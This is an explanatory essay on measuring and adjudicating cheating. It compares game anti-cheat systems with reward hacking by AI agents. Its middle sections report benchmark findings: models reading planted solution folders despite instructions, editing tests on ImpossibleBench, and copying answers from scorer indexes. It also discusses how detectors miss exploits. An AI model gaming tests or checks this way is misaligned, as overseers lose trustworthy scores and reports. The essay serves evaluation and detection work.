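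## Measuring how often cheating happens

The number of cheaters a detector catches is a poor guide to how much cheating there is, because it leaves out everyone the detector missed. When a detector catches 100 cheaters, the total is about 111 if its recall (the share of cheaters it catches) is 90%, but 1,000 if its recall is 10%. To calculate recall, the operator would need to know how many cheaters the detector missed, which is the original problem. According to PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works*, some players of the shooter asked how the developers could know what percentage of cheaters they had stopped when nobody can find the most successful ones.

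### EA's match infection rate

Electronic Arts (EA), the publisher of *Battlefield 6*, measures cheating by its match infection rate, the share of matches affected by at least one cheater. EA_Leeuw, a community manager at the company, explains in *Battlefield 6 - Anticheat Update - Season 1* that EA prefers this rate to a count of bans because a ban often comes after the cheater has ruined a match.

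EA's *Battlefield 6 - Anticheat Metrics - January* (2026) measures cheating as the share of all matches that included a confirmed or suspected cheater. EA bans every confirmed cheater. The evidence against a suspected cheater, such as reports from other players or footage on social media, may be too weak for a ban.

The rate includes suspected cheaters as well as detected ones, but it misses any cheater who triggers no signal and whom nobody reports. A player who posts on EA's forum as Cru3lr4Ge made a similar objection, that the rate seems to reflect only cheats EA has already detected, though this overlooks the suspects.

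The rate also describes matches rather than players. If a share *q* of players cheat and they join matches at random, the chance that a match with *n* players includes at least one cheater is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If about one in 1,850 players cheats, 3.4% of 64-player matches will have at least one cheater. Ten-player matches reach the same rate when about one in 290 players cheats. The share of matches with a cheater could therefore rise just because more people were playing the larger modes.

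### Battlefield 6 from the beta to September 2026

EA estimated that 6.9% of matches had a cheater when the Battlefield 6 open beta began. The rate was close to 2% by the end of the beta and averaged about 2% in the week after the game's release in October 2025. The table shows selected months since then, using the figures first published for each month. These figures come from EA's updates and, from July, from reports such as Kicevski (2026), *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*.

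| Month | Infection rate, lowest to highest | Rate at the end | Attempts blocked | Cheat products failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.03% to 3.09% | 3.09% | 580,389 | 206 of 224 |
| January 2026 | 2.38% to 3.60% | 3.60% | 384,918 | 212 of 224 |
| March | 2.30% to 3.27% | 2.97% | 333,832 | 217 of 226 |
| April | 2.39% to 4.95% | 4.68% | 168,568 | 91 of 99 |
| May | 3.14% to 5.61% | 5.09% | 218,695 | 101 of 110 |
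| June | 5.52% to 6.59% | 6.59% | 226,592 | 107 of 112 |
| July (new definition) | 4.62% to 5.74% | 4.76% | 277,649 | 100 of 104 |
| August | 2.89% to 4.64% | 3.24% | 327,756 | 105 of 110 |
| September | 3.27% to 3.64% | 3.41% | 439,945 | 107 of 111 |

("Products" includes cheat programs and devices, their sellers, and the communities around them.)

EA revises these figures as more evidence comes in. It lowered its figure for December 31 from 3.09% to 2.28% a month later, and raised its figure for the start of June from 5.09% to 5.52%. The December revision is nearly as large as the difference between that month's highest and lowest rates, so the newest figure in the series is always provisional.

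### Blocked attempts and failing products

The last two columns can look good while the rate rises. In June, EA blocked 226,592 cheating attempts and considered 107 of the 112 cheat products it was tracking to be failing, yet the rate reached its highest level since the game's release.

A large number of blocked attempts may mean strong defences or many cheaters. Between December and June, blocked attempts fell by 61% while the infection rate more than doubled. Fewer people may have tried to cheat, or more of them may have got through. We can't tell which from the number of blocked attempts, because it leaves out the attempts that succeeded. In August, blocked attempts rose and the infection rate fell.

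A different weakness of the share of failing products is that it gives every product equal weight. If cheaters abandon the products that fail, the five that still work may supply most of the cheating. EA also defines failing broadly, to include detection notices and downtime, so a product counted as failing may soon be back in use. The list of products changes too. In April, EA left out 116 long-inactive threats, and the failing share dropped from 96% to 92% without any product necessarily having improved.

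A builder who reports fixing 107 of 112 known exploits in an agent's environment would be making the same mistake, because training may push the agent towards the remaining five.

### What else moves the rate

In May, the infection rate changed roughly as a measure of cheating should. EA had held back several new detections and turned them all on when ranked play began on May 12. According to EA, the rate fell from 5.61% on May 11 to 3.14% on May 19. Most cheat makers then switched to faking compliance with one of the game's hardware checks, and the rate rose back to 5.09% by the end of the month.

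At other times, the measured rate of cheating changed partly or entirely because the way of measuring it changed. One of the two main reasons EA gives for the rise in January is that it had become much better at detecting six "stealth" cheats, which are designed to avoid attracting reports. Those cheats may have been just as common before, in which case the earlier rates were too low.

Player reports caused the opposite error by inflating the rate. In August, EA said that the rate had been rising steadily without any matching change in known cheating groups or tools, because players were reporting honest players, particularly very good ones who spend most of their time in vehicles. One account had reported virtually every player in every match. Kicevski reported that June's closing figure fell from 6.59% to 4.62% when EA changed the definition to filter out such reports. About 30% of the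 original figure came from matches that EA no longer counts.

The new definition excludes a player who has attracted reports for a long time, repeatedly passes manual review and triggers no other signal. A very careful cheater could fit that description too. EA argues that cheaters don't last long enough to build such a history because it bans most of them within their first few matches or hours, but it can know this only about the cheaters it catches.

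The change also makes the recent improvement look bigger than it was. Between the end of June and the end of September, the rate fell by only about a quarter on the new definition, but it appears to have halved in the figures first published, from 6.59% to 3.41%. Since the new definition can only remove matches from the count, September's rate would have been at least 3.41% under the old one, which is still above the rate first published for December.

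The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Kicevski reports that the rate had already dropped to 2.89% by August 25, three days before EA announced full enforcement of the hardware check. Full enforcement can't have caused that drop, but the warnings EA had been showing players for weeks might have.

### Valve's trap in Dota 2

A trap avoids much of this guesswork. The operator plants something that no honest player would touch, so touching it is evidence of cheating.

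Valve used a honeypot in its strategy game *Dota 2*, as Kerr reported in *Valve uses "honeypot" to catch and permanently ban 40,000 cheaters in Dota* (2023). Some players were running software that read information the client used internally but never displayed. Once Valve understood the method, it released an update that added a section of data that the cheats could read but normal play never would. Valve then permanently banned more than 40,000 accounts, all of which had read the planted data. It said this gave it "extremely high confidence" that each ban was deserved.

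The trap avoided false accusations much better than it measured how common cheating was. It caught only cheats that read the client's data in that particular way, so 40,000 is a minimum for the number of cheating accounts. Valve also didn't say how many accounts had played with the trap in place, so we can't calculate a rate from that number.

### Traps in text games

An agent's tester can put a trap in every run and calculate a rate. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this in May 2026 with 21 text-based games, including *Wordle*, *Sudoku* and *Battleship*. They gave each agent a simulated set of files alongside the game and planted four kinds of exploit:

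- **A hidden solution.** One of the files contains the answer.
- **A bug in the rules.** The agent can read the game's source code, which has a flaw. In *Wordle*, for instance, if the agent guesses a word that is too short, the game fills in the missing letters from the secret word.
- **The opponent's instructions.** In a two-player game, a file reveals what the other player has been told.
- **A channel to the opponent.** The agent can write to a file whose contents the game shows to the other player on every turn.

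Software between the agent and the game checks every action, so nobody has to judge the transcripts. Each agent plays three games in a row and remembers the earlier ones. The hack rate is the share of these three-game runs in which the agent used a planted exploit at least once.

The average rate across 12 models was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also differed widely between traps. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of any model for the bugs, at 8%, and by far the highest for writing to the opponent, at 31.4%. A tester who had planted only one kind of exploit would have ranked the models quite differently.

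Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the games. Most models cheated more when winning honestly was harder, for example when *Wordle* allowed two guesses instead of six. Once an agent had cheated in one game, it almost always cheated again in later ones. This makes it less likely that the cheating was accidental, although a weak model may still trigger a bug without noticing.

### An answer folder in Terminal-Bench

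In August, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the same method to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers added an "admin" folder with each task's reference solution and tests to the agent's workspace, as if someone had left it there by mistake. Monitoring software records any attempt to read or change those files.

Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

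| Model | No warning | Avoid any "hacking vulnerability" | Avoid any information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

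Roth and colleagues consider the second column of rates the most realistic, because a builder can tell an agent not to cheat but can't describe a flaw that nobody has found yet. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. It didn't help with Gemini, whose rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%, though with fewer than 90 runs per cell that increase could be chance. For the same reason, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in that column means very little, and a measured rate of zero is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

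The first column is harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the text they print only describes the folder's contents. An agent given no warning therefore breaks no explicit rule by reading the files. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The monitor counts this the same as a run in which an agent copies the solution and doesn't disclose it. The figure is therefore useful for checking whether scores are valid, but it is a poor measure of dishonesty.

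The later columns are less ambiguous. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the scripts inside.

As with the *Dota 2* trap, the rates are a minimum. An agent that fools the verifier without touching the folder counts as honest.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) catches a wider range of cheating methods by making tasks impossible to pass honestly. It changes the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. An agent can then pass only by violating the description, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases or by editing the tests. Every pass therefore counts as cheating. The best models of 2025 cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more often.

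Newer models still cheat. Roth and colleagues also tested every model in the table above except Gemini on *ImpossibleBench*, and these four cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. The same four cheated at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking in programming. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four in the admin-folder test and the least on *ImpossibleBench*.

So these models have no single cheating rate. *ImpossibleBench* probably gives figures near the top of the range because the agent has no honest way to pass. Its tasks are also ambiguous, as real ones sometimes are. A programmer whose tests contradict the description might reasonably decide that the description is out of date. The best response is to report the contradiction, but an agent that follows the tests isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

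### Flaws that nobody planted

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses the kinds of weaknesses found in ordinary benchmarks, such as scoring scripts and leftover data in the agent's workspace. Every task can be solved honestly. In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 found the scorer's index, which already listed the right entries, and copied the answer in two steps. The benchmark separately records that the answer was correct and that the run was an exploit.

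Among 13 models from 2024 and 2025, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share a design and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning (RL).

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
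|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Searching logs | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Making programs faster | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstructing files | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.1% to 2.6% | 10.0% to 18.5% |

This is what one would expect if RL reinforces exploits, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Unlike R1-Zero, V3 was trained on examples that may have taught it to do tasks in the expected way. Among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, those that rely more on RL for reasoning also have higher rates, but these models differ in many other ways too. RL doesn't always lead to a high rate, since the two Claude models that scored 0% were also trained partly with RL.

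When the honest work became longer and the available exploits stayed the same, the cheating rate rose from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be conclusive individually, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

The environment mattered at least as much. Protecting the scoring files, checking each step and restricting what agents could read cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often agents succeeded.

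Without planted traps, the benchmark has to detect exploits with general rules, so it again risks missing cheaters. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules hadn't flagged found no exploits. This is reassuring, but with only 50 runs checked, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain exploits. At 6%, the true average exploit rate would be about 12% instead of 6.5%.

### How far a trap can be trusted

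A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. How often an agent cheats depends on two things:

rate of cheating = chance of finding an exploit × chance of using it once found.

An obvious trap mostly measures how often an agent uses the exploits it finds, rather than how often it finds them. Suppose an agent finds an exploit in 2% of runs and uses 30% of those it finds. It cheats in 0.6% of runs, but an obvious trap would suggest 30%. A more capable successor that is no more willing to cheat, but finds an exploit in 40% of runs, would cheat in 12%. The trap's result would overstate how often the first agent cheats, but it would be a useful warning about the successor.

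The *Wordle* experiments show that cheating depends heavily on how easy the exploit is to find. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the hidden solution in every run when the instructions said where it was, and never when they had to look for it. The timing of cheating also suggests that ease of discovery matters. In the admin-folder test, half of the agents that cheated after a general warning did so in the first quarter of the run, whereas in BenchShield's collection of exploits, most of them unplanted, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through.

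A trap can also be so obvious that it catches fewer agents. In the text games, the hidden solution had an average exploit rate of 12.7%, compared with 34.8% for the bugs in the rules. Some agents may have recognised that the answer file was off limits but treated a bug as part of the game. Testers should therefore plant several exploits that vary in how visible and how blatant they are, and report separately how many agents found each one and how many used it.

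A trap also becomes less useful once its targets know about it. After Valve's announcement, any competent cheat maker would check which parts of the client's data the game itself reads. Roth and colleagues have published all 89 Terminal-Bench environments and the records of their runs, so others can check the results, but future models can also be trained on this material. If the next generation of models never opens the admin folder, they may cheat less in general, or they may only have learned to avoid folders called "admin". To tell which, a tester can keep a second set of traps private, with different names, locations and types of exploit. If the cheating rate falls on the public set but not on the private one, the models have learned to avoid the public traps.

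## Reaching a verdict without punishing honest play

A detector's flag is a reason to look more closely at a player or a run, but someone still has to decide whether cheating occurred. How much the flag should count depends on the detector's error rates and on how common cheating is among the players or runs it examines.

### What one flag proves

XGuardian, which identifies cheaters in *Counter-Strike 2* by how players aim, has a recall of 90.7% and a false positive rate of 4.1% in its best published results. If it examined 10,000 players, of whom 2% cheat, it would flag about 181 of the 200 cheaters and about 402 of the 9,800 honest players. Only 31% of the 583 flagged players would be cheaters.

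In general, if a share *q* of players cheat, and the detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the chance that a flagged player is a cheater is

*qr* ÷ (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

If half the players cheat, the same detector's flags are right about 96% of the time. But operators report cheating rates closer to 2%. Chess.com's *State Of Chess Returns* puts the rate at under 2% for most editions of Titled Tuesday, a regular online event for titled players.

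These results are illustrative, because XGuardian's published rates are not ordinary ones. If the test instead flags about 93% of cheaters and 9% of honest players, as estimated earlier, the 31% falls to about 17%.

Exploit rates vary much more between AI agents than cheating rates do between chess events. Gray Swan measured exploit rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those rates, a detector that matched XGuardian's published performance would be right about 15% of the time when it flagged GPT-6.2 Astra and 97% of the time when it flagged Gemini 3.8 Flash. It would be unfair to presume a player guilty because others from the same country cheat a lot, but a builder has less reason to ignore a model's record. However, a rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

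### Why a second flag often adds little

A second flag can help a lot. Each flag multiplies the odds that a player is cheating by 0.907 ÷ 0.041, or about 22. If 2% of players cheat, the odds start at 1 to 49. One flag raises them to about 0.45 to 1, which is the 31% above, and a second raises them to about 10 to 1, or 91%.

This works only if the two flags are independent, meaning that an honest player who has been flagged once is no more likely than any other honest player to be flagged again. Two flags from the same detector are seldom independent, because an honest player with an unusual mouse setting or very quick reactions will still have them in the next match. Suppose honest players flagged once have a 50% chance of a second flag, and cheaters have a 95% chance. The second flag then multiplies the odds that the player is cheating by only 1.9, which raises the probability from 31% to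 46%.

The same problem arises with agent tasks. If a task asks an agent to repair a test script, every honest solution edits the tests, so a detector that looks for edited tests may flag a hundred honest runs for the same reason. Evidence from a different source, such as the host's record of a downloaded answer file, is better corroboration than another flag from the same detector.

### The Dream case

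Speedrunning has a good example of how to build a statistical case. In October 2020, the YouTuber Dream livestreamed attempts at a *Minecraft* record. To reach the final boss, a runner needs up to 12 eyes of ender, each made from an ender pearl and powder from a blaze rod. The fastest way to get pearls is to trade gold with creatures called piglins, which give a random item in return. Other creatures, called blazes, drop a rod half the time when killed.

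Viewers noticed that Dream was remarkably lucky with both. The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) counted the outcomes over six consecutive streams:

| | Attempts | Successes | Known chance | Expected successes | Chance of doing at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades that gave pearls | 262 | 42 | 20 in 423 (4.7%) | 12.4 | 1 in 177 billion |
| Blazes that dropped a rod | 305 | 211 | 1 in 2 | 152.5 | 1 in 114 billion |

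Multiplying the two chances gives 1 in 20 sextillion. The moderators called this estimate naive, because people had picked these streams for their luck. They imagined an investigator, "Shifty Sam", who wants to frame Dream and can choose which data to report. Then they calculated an upper limit on how often Sam could find luck this extreme in an unmodified game. The Speedrun.com thread *Verification rejected* reproduces the steps:

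1. **Stopping when ahead.** A runner may stop after a very good run, so the data tends to end on good luck. The moderators assumed the worst case, in which Sam recalculates the odds after every trade and stops when they look most damning. This changed the pearl figure to 1 in 82 billion and the rod figure to 1 in 21 billion.
2. **Choosing the streams.** The six streams were those since Dream's return to public streaming, out of 11 speedrun streams in all. Sam could have reported any unbroken sequence from the 11, and there are 11 × 12 ÷ 2 = 66 of them. If one sequence has a chance *p* of looking this lucky, the chance that at least one of 66 does is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁶. The pearl figure became 1 in 1.2 billion.
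3. **Choosing the runner.** Sam could have picked anyone, so the moderators allowed for 1,000 runners. The pearl figure became 1 in 1.2 million. The rod figure needed neither of these two corrections, since people looked at the rods only because of the pearls.
4. **Combining the two.** Many different pairs of results have an equally small product, so multiplying the figures would exaggerate the case. The moderators used Fisher's method, which for two results with product *Q* gives *Q*(1 − ln *Q*), here about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.
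5. **Choosing what to count.** Sam could also have tried flint, string or other random items. The moderators allowed for ten kinds of event, which make 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, and multiplied by 90.

The corrections raised the original probability by a factor of more than two billion, but the final bound of 1 in 7.5 trillion was still too low for luck to be a plausible explanation.

The bound is an upper limit on the chance that anyone in the community would ever see comparable luck in an unmodified game. The chance that Dream was innocent is different because it also depends on how common modified games are, just as the meaning of a flag depends on how many players cheat. But how common they are hardly matters here. Even if the moderators had initially put the chance that any runner had raised these odds at one in a million, the evidence would still favour a modified game by millions to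 one.

With probabilities this small, a mistake in the model is a much more plausible explanation than luck, so the moderators read the game's code. They confirmed the 20-in-423 chance in its files and found that nothing in that version resets the random number generator used for trades. Blaze drops use a newly created generator each time, so a single bug was very unlikely to have biased both. Other top runners hadn't had such luck.

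Dream denied cheating and published a 19-page reply by an astrophysicist he had hired, who put the odds at 1 in 100 million. That is 75,000 times more likely than the moderators' bound. The moderators rejected the reply, as Smith reported in *Dream’s report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team*, and pointed out that even the astrophysicist's figure suggested a modified game.

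On May 30, 2021, Dream admitted that a forbidden modification had been running during about six of his streams, according to Kotaku Australia (2021). He said he had used it to save time in other videos and hadn't known it was active. PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run* adds that he had been "99% sure" it wasn't running, and that logs had wrongly seemed to confirm this. The statistical evidence had correctly indicated a modification, but it couldn't establish whether he knew it was running.

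### When nobody knows the honest odds

The *Minecraft* moderators could calculate the odds for an honest player because the game's files contain them, but nobody can look up the chance that a strong chess player wins 50 games in a row.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, has publicly questioned the online results of several leading players since 2023, including Hikaru Nakamura. *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), from the international chess federation (FIDE), sets out his defence and the complaints against him. According to FIDE's Fair Play Commission, he relied mainly on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. The experts it consulted considered accuracy scores and performance ratings unreliable as proof of cheating, and found Nakamura's streaks fully consistent with normal play. One expert, David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's own parameters to the top 50 blitz players on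 Chess.com and found nothing abnormal. Two others endorsed Rosenthal's method in *Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (2024).

Streaks mislead people because a streak that is unlikely in the next few games can be expected somewhere in a long record. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of winning the next 50. But over 10,000 games, that player should have about 38 separate streaks of at least 50 wins. Someone who searches the whole record and reports one streak is cherry-picking, as Shifty Sam would.

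Kramnik replies that publishing accurate statistics isn't an accusation, that his findings were preliminary, and that he has offered them for independent review. The experts objected that he had not disclosed his data and methods. The *Minecraft* moderators also publicly named their suspect, but they published their counts, corrections and code, so Dream's expert could dispute specific parts of the analysis.

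An agent's chance of succeeding honestly is usually as hard to know as a chess player's. If a new model solves a task that every earlier model failed, it may have cheated or it may simply be better. For some tasks, though, the builder can add a test for cheating with known odds. Suppose a task has 20 places where either of two answers is equally correct, such as the order of two items. The builder tosses a coin to choose each one for the answer key, and the verifier accepts both. An agent that hasn't seen the key has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 choices, provided that the tosses are independent of the agent's habits.

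### A procedure for judging agent runs

The Dream investigation translates fairly directly into a procedure for agents, and some of it becomes easier.

1. **Fix the test before looking.** The builder writes down what to measure, what to compare it with and which result would count as cheating. If one strange run prompted the suspicion, the builder leaves that run out and collects new ones. The moderators couldn't ask Dream to repeat October 2020, so they needed elaborate corrections. A builder can run the same agent on the same task again, and new runs don't need correcting for the way the first one was chosen.
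2. **Correct for the number of runs and checks.** If an honest run has a chance *p* of failing a check, then *m* checks produce at least one false alarm with a chance of at most *mp*. With 100,000 runs and 20 checks on each, *m* is two million, so a one-in-a-million oddity should turn up about twice even if every run is honest. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 1% requires a threshold of 0.01 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1 in 200 million, for each check.
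3. **Correct for stopping.** Some monitors score a run after every command and report the most suspicious moment. The builder should compare that peak with the peaks in honest runs of similar length, since a long run has more chances to look bad.
4. **Look for a mechanism.** The builder tries to find the file, command or download that produced the score, removes it and scores the work again. It is just as important to look for an innocent cause, such as a bug in the verifier that passes everyone. Failing to find a mechanism isn't proof of innocence, as Dream's logs showed.
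5. **Rule on the score separately from the intent.** Dream's run was invalid whether or not he knew about the modification, and the same goes for an agent's score under NIST's definition of cheating.

A threshold of 1 in 200 million suits a verdict that rests on an improbable result alone, but it is far too strict for deciding which runs to examine. If a person will then look for the mechanism behind a result, the first check can be much looser.

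### How much people review

In large games, people can examine only a small share of the cases. Chess.com has a fair play team of 30 and closes more than 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules, according to TarjeiJS in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*. Its *Titled Review Process Explained* says 90% of these closures are automatic, while cases against titled players go through a review process. The other 10% would be more than 300 cases a month for each team member, and some members develop detection software instead of reviewing cases.

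The site received over 1.2 million reports in January 2026 and closed 152,000 accounts, or 0.52% of active users. Only 11 of those accounts belonged to titled players, according to its January *Fair Play Update* (2026). In March, it closed 130,000 accounts, 18 of which belonged to titled players. The March *Fair Play Update* (2026) says that a player's report almost always starts an automatic review, so a report alone does not decide the case.

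Automatic closures have to be extremely accurate at this scale. If one in a thousand were wrong, Chess.com would wrongly close about 90 accounts a month.

*Call of Duty* shows how automatic bans can punish innocent players. Its anti-cheat, Ricochet, searched the computer's memory for text associated with cheats, including the words "Trigger Bot". Anyone could send another player a message containing those words, which put them in the memory of that player's computer and could get the player banned. Hitmarker's *Activision patches anti-cheat workaround used to ban innocent Call of Duty players* reports that some well-known players had their reputations damaged before Activision, the publisher, unbanned them. Activision said a "small number" of accounts were affected, but Insider Gaming's *Exploit Reveals RICOCHET Anti-Cheat has Falsely Banned Thousands of Players* put the number in the thousands.

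A detector that searches an agent's trajectory for phrases such as "answer key" has the same flaw, because the phrase may come from a web page the agent happened to open.

*Call of Duty* staff also review replay clips by hand, starting with players the software has already flagged, according to PC Gamer's *Call of Duty devs admit Ricochet anticheat did not hit the mark*. This uses their time efficiently, since cheating is more common among flagged players. Netflix promises more in *Games Moderation Appeals*, which states that people review reported behaviour manually, that no sanction relies solely on automation, and that the number of reports doesn't decide the outcome.

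### Who hears an appeal

An appeal is most useful when someone who didn't make the original decision hears it. At Chess.com, the same team reviews cases and decides appeals, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. The site is more careful with prize events, where a committee hears any appeal against a disqualification or suspension under the *Chess.com Prize Events Rule Violations Penalty Guidelines*. The committee includes at least two arbiters or titled players, one of them from outside the company, and the player gets a written reply within a week. Lichess' *Appeal* page says the site answers appeals only from the affected account or its email address.

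Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement for XGuardian, in which a ban requires several reviewers to reach the same conclusion and a separate team hears appeals. Independence matters here for much the same reason as it does for flags, since reviewers who have already made up their minds are likely to repeat their own mistakes.

An agent in training can't appeal a penalty, and nobody appeals on its behalf. A builder can make up for this by having someone who took no part in the original decisions review a random sample of penalised runs. If 12 of 100 sampled penalties turn out to be wrong, the detector needs work before training continues.

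### What a reviewer of agent runs should see

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a detector's explanations bias the people who review its cases. Four experienced reviewers each judged six *Counter-Strike 2* cases, half of them with XGuardian's explanation of which moments looked suspicious. Reviewers averaged just under two minutes per case with the explanations and about three and a half without them. The only wrong decision was made without an explanation.

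Two of the cases were honest players whom XGuardian had wrongly flagged. All four reviewers cleared the honest player they judged with the explanation, but two of them rated their confidence at only 3 out of 5. All four gave at least 4 for the honest player they judged without it. The study is far too small to settle the question, and the reviewers saw different cases with and without explanations, but it suggests that explanations save time and may make reviewers slightly more likely to doubt an honest player.

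A reviewer of agent runs should therefore get the evidence before the detector's opinion:

- the task and the rules, as they stood when the run began;
- the submitted files, and the host's record of where each one and the score came from;
- the suspicious steps, with enough of the run on either side to show what the agent was trying to do;
- several honest solutions to the same task, including unusual ones;
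- what the agent said about its methods in its final report.

The reviewer should record a first judgement before seeing the detector's rating, and shouldn't see the model's name. The model's record belongs in the base rate, and a reviewer who also considers it will count it twice. Reviewers should be allowed to answer "can't tell". It helps to mix in some runs that the builder knows to be honest, because reviewers who see only flagged runs may come to expect guilt. The verdicts on these honest runs also let the builder estimate how often the reviewers are wrong.

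### The costs of each kind of error

How sure a judge needs to be depends on what each mistake costs.

| | Verdict against honest play | Missed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Online game | A person loses an account, purchases and perhaps a reputation | More spoiled matches until the cheater is caught |
| Speedrun leaderboard | A runner loses a real record | A false record stands until someone disproves it |
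| Agent benchmark | A model's score is too low, and its maker may look dishonest | The score is too high, and buyers trust it |
| Agent training | The agent learns to avoid a good solution | The agent learns to repeat the exploit |

Public suspicion can severely harm people. In the FIDE case, the Czech grandmaster David Navara described panic attacks, poor sleep and a 68-point fall in his rating after people publicly suspected him of cheating, although no tribunal had found that he did.

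If a wrong verdict costs *W* and a missed exploit costs *M*, acting against a suspect is worthwhile when the chance of cheating is greater than

*W* ÷ (*W* + *M*).

If a wrong ban is 20 times as bad as leaving a cheater alone for now, the operator should be at least 95% sure before banning, and one XGuardian flag, at 31%, falls far short. If a missed exploit in training is four times as bad as a wrong penalty, anything above 20% is enough, so the same flag would justify a penalty. These ratios are invented, but a builder who copies a game's threshold without working out how bad each error is in training will probably be too lenient.

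Dhinge and colleagues made the opposite choice for *Counter-Strike*, preferring their neural network to their decision tree because it flagged fewer honest players, although the tree was more accurate overall (96.2% against 88.6%). If 2% of fights involved an aimbot, about 56% of the network's flags would be correct, compared with 41% of the tree's. That is a sensible choice for a game, where a flag may lead to a ban. For training an AI agent, the tree might be better, since it catches far more of the cheating.

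Wrong penalties still do damage in training. Suppose an unusual method solves a task every time, but a detector mistakes it for an exploit in 30% of runs. If a correct solution scores 1, a failure 0 and a flagged run −1, the method averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A conventional method that works only half the time but is never flagged averages 0.5, so training would favour the worse method. These penalties fall most heavily on the inventive solutions that developers often want from a capable agent. Testing the detector only on ordinary honest solutions won't reveal this, so the builder needs to test it on unusual ones too.

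Missing an exploit during training is usually worse than missing a cheater in a game. The cheater can still be banned later, but deleting the exploit's run doesn't undo what the agent has already learned from it.

A builder can also leave a doubtful run out of training, so that it earns neither a reward nor a penalty. This avoids reinforcing a possible exploit, and an honest solution loses only one chance to be reinforced. It works best when doubtful runs are rare. If the detector marks every unusual solution as doubtful, the agent never learns from any of them, so a person should examine at least some.

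## Responding when the adversary adapts

Once a judge has decided that a player or an agent cheated, nearly any response by the operator gives the cheater some information. If a cheat stops working as soon as the operator detects it, its maker learns which version failed. Game operators therefore weigh what a sanction prevents against what it reveals. People who train agents face the same choice, but an agent in training can adapt to a penalty much faster than a cheat maker can adapt to bans.

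### What each sanction tells a cheater

| Response | What the cheater learns | Main cost to honest players |
|---|---|---|
| Instant block | This version failed, just now | A better-hidden version may arrive sooner |
| Delayed bans in waves | Something in the past days or weeks gave the cheat away | They keep meeting the cheater until the wave |
| Matching cheaters with one another | Little at first, though the opponents may seem oddly good | An innocent suspect has to play against cheaters |
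| Patching the flaw | The exploit no longer works | Few, unless the patch breaks something |
| Legal action | The operator knows who sells the cheat | It may take a long time to help |

Bans are less effective when a new account is free. In *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, Phillip Koskinas, who works on Riot's Vanguard, admits that Vanguard can keep a determined cheater out of *Valorant* only for a while. Bans last longer in South Korea, where players need a national identity number, so a banned cheater has to buy a new identity. Epic Games has shortened its ban for a first offence in *Fortnite*. Since April 2025, according to its *Where can I learn more about the changes to cheating offenses?*, a first offence has brought a one-year ban from matches, and a second brings a lifetime ban.

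Matching suspected cheaters with one another is useful when the operator can't yet prove that they cheat. TechRadar (2020) reported that the developer of *Call of Duty: Warzone* would start doing this. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) describes a later version, in which a pool for accounts under investigation held less than 0.15% of players. Players who join a suspect's party also enter the pool until they leave the party. Activision had recently sped up its reviews so that accounts would spend less time in the pool, which matters because some suspects are innocent.

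Patching is the only response in the table that removes the exploit itself, so it also works against cheaters nobody has identified. Legal action targets the seller instead of the player. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) lists cease-and-desist notices among the company's tools but gives no figures on how well they work.

### Why operators delay bans

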